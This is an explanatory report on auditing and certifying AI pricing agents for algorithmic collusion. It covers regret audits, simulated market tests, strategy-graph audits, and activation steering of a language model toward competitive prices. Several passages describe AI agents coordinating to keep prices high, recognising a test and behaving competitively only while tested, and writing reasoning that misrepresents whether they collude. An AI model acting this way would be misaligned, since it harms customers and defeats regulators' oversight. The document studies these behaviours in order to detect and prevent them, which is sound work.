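Passing means that, for some plausible cost, the seller charged close to its most profitable price given what its rivals charged. If every seller has almost no regret at its true cost, prices end up competitive. Failing is harder to interpret, because a badly made agent also has high regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that such agents fail too, since a firm has little business reason to use software that prices badly. Tran and Yu's deviation audit better distinguishes badly made agents from collusive ones.

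If an auditor allows for a wide range of possible costs, an agent that charges high prices can pass the audit. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two Q-learning agents with costs of 0.10 and 0.20, which mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65 instead of the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first agent's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the agent would pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible, even though the agent had used its correct cost and nobody had lied about it.

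The remedy is to investigate what costs are reasonable, or to make suppliers record the costs their customers enter. This would be hard for apartments, because a landlord who signs a lease today gives up the chance of a better tenant next month, and the value of that chance depends on future demand.

A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. The auditor's tolerance matters more than it seems to, because a firm loses little profit by charging slightly more than its best price. If the auditor tolerates a regret of 1 per period, both firms in the test market could charge about $1.65, well over a third of the way to the monopoly price. A tolerance of 0.1 would limit them to about $1.53, but the formula would require a hundred times as much data.

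### One seller passes and prices stay high

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows a further gap. In the paper's simplest market, the cheaper seller gets every customer, units cost nothing to produce and customers pay up to $1, so competition would push the price almost to zero. One seller uses a learning algorithm that ends up with almost no regret. The other draws its prices at random with fixed odds and never reacts to anything, so it can't threaten anyone.

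An example shows how this keeps prices high. Suppose the second seller never charges less than 37 cents and picks its price at random, so that the price is above *p* dollars with probability 0.37/*p*. If the learner charges 50 cents, it wins 74% of customers and earns 37 cents on average. If it charges just under $1, it wins 37% of them and earns the same average. A tiny change to the second seller's probabilities makes the higher price slightly more profitable, so the learner settles just under $1. The second seller wins the other 63% of customers at lower prices and also earns about 37 cents on average. Customers pay about 74 cents on average, which matches the paper's numerical results.

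The learner would pass a regret audit. The second seller would fail, because it could earn almost $1 by always charging slightly less than the learner. An audit therefore protects customers only if it covers both sellers. A landlord who buys a certified agent may still charge high rents if the building next door uses unaudited software.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues think the definition may need to include it. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that collusion requires both sellers to be complicit, and the learner is only competing. That seems a fair judgement of the learner, since a seller should always have some way to avoid colluding. But clearing the learner doesn't help the customers. Hartline concedes that a regulator may struggle to distinguish a seller that manipulates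 the market from one that simply prices badly, and concludes that regulation has to cover both.

### Testing an agent before sale

A regret audit uses prices customers have already paid, so it comes too late for a landlord choosing her first agent. It also doesn't show what the agent would do in another market, because a profit-seeking agent whose rivals always compete will price competitively and pass the audit.

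A simulated market can reveal more because the tester knows the costs and demand and chooses the rival. She could start both firms at $1.925 and run the agent first against a rival that never changes its price, then against one that responds to any price cut by charging the competitive price forever. A capable profit-seeking agent would undercut the first rival but keep its price at $1.925 against the second. A refusing agent would initially cut its price to about $1.66 against both.

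Hartline, Long and Zhang doubt that such tests can show an agent is safe. Pricing software takes in far more combinations of data than anyone could test, and the real market may differ from the simulation. Software can also follow the rules only while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's did when it detected an emissions test.

In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, a preliminary draft, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose that an auditor freeze the firms' pricing software so that it stops learning, then check what it would charge after each combination of past prices. The auditor draws an arrow from each combination to the prices that would follow.

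She looks in the resulting graph for patterns typical of reward and punishment. She measures how many arrows lead directly to the prices where the firms settle, and how often the routes between combinations pass through the same point. Both measures correlated strongly with profit gain among Q-learning agents. The approach would be harder to use on a language model, whose next price may depend on a hundred past periods and its own notes.

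### A certificate for pricing agents

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that firms should have to show that a reasoning agent prices competitively before they use it. Riemer and colleagues don't design the full test, but they set out what it should require:

- The test markets stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train agents to pass them.
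- Testers judge an agent by its prices and profits, not by what it writes. Low profit isn't enough, because the agent also has to price sensibly near the competitive level.
- The agent faces copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate covers a fixed prompt template. Further training or an extra system prompt voids it.

The second requirement would have flagged the small DeepSeek model, which had almost no profit gain at an average price of $2.07. But it works poorly alongside the third. A refusing agent that meets a stubborn colluder should charge about $1.66, well above the competitive price. Its profit gain of about 1.65 would then make it look more collusive than a monopolist. Its regret is zero, so regret would be the better measure in tests against colluders.

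Riemer and colleagues also made the DeepSeek model price competitively by steering it, which means changing its internal activity while it writes. They used ten earlier runs to estimate, for each period, how much profit the agents would later earn. They then calculated a direction in the model's internal activity from the 50 largest shifts towards collusion and the 50 largest towards competition. Steering the model towards competition brought the average price to $1.494, close to the competitive $1.473, with a profit gain of only 0.013.

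Steering also worked when the researchers multiplied prices by 3.2 or 10, and on larger models from another family. It was less effective when they steered only some of the agents in a market. These runs started near the competitive price, so they don't show whether steering would bring down a price that was already high. Steering is easy to reverse. Using the same direction with the opposite sign raised the profit gain to 0.781, so a certificate would need to ensure that the buyer couldn't flip the sign.

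A certifier can't rely on reading an agent's reasoning. Riemer and colleagues found that what language models write before setting a price is an unreliable sign of whether they collude, as did Lee and Park (2026) in *Faithful yet Collusive*.

### Objections to certification

Certification could be expensive, especially if every new prompt or model version needs another test. A large supplier like RealPage could spread the cost over millions of apartments, but a small one couldn't, so the requirement might protect RealPage from new competitors. A broader certificate, covering a model in many markets, would be cheaper but would provide less evidence about the model's behavior in each one. Riemer and colleagues reject the cheaper alternative of monitoring agents after release, because agents can coordinate without leaving evidence that a regulator could act on.

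Developers may also train agents to pass simulated tests. Keeping the tests secret helps, but an agent could still recognise a test from its general features and compete only during the test. Riemer and colleagues suggest looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity, then steering the model to behave as if it were in a real market. A regret audit is less vulnerable because it uses real sales, so an agent that behaves well throughout the audit has given customers lower prices. The two methods would work best together, with a simulated test before the agent is sold and an audit afterwards where there is enough data.

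Certification would also treat software more strictly than people, but the unfairness is limited, because a firm can always pass a regret audit by competing, whatever its rivals do. In practice, firms could evade a rule that covered only autonomous agents. A landlord, for example, could have a manager approve every recommended rent and claim that a person had set it. The rule would therefore also have to cover software that recommends prices.

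### Who would pay for it

A landlord has little reason to pay for a certificate that mainly benefits her tenants. If her rival would otherwise keep matching her high price, a certified agent could cut her profit from 33.75 to 22.30. She might even buy an agent that failed, expecting it to coordinate well. Publishing the names of agents that fail could therefore help their suppliers unless the law also keeps those agents off the market.

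Coordination costs customers more than it earns the firms, so tenants, for example, could in principle pay landlords to compete and still save money. But thousands of tenants can't easily organise such a payment, and each would benefit from lower rents even if only the others paid.

Some businesses might pay for their own protection. Hartline, Long and Zhang suggest that platforms such as Airbnb and eBay may want to recommend only pricing software that won't expose them to price-fixing claims. A supplier that promises to cover its customers' legal losses would also want to know how its agent behaves. But both would care most about conduct that could lead to a lawsuit, and matching a rival's public prices without an agreement rarely leads to one.

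A certificate showing that an agent refuses lawful coordination would probably need to be required by law. If every landlord in a city had to use certified software, none would have to worry that other landlords' agents were still free to coordinate. Suppliers could pay for the tests through a common fee, but the regulator should choose the tester, because a tester who depends on suppliers for business has a reason to let their agents pass.
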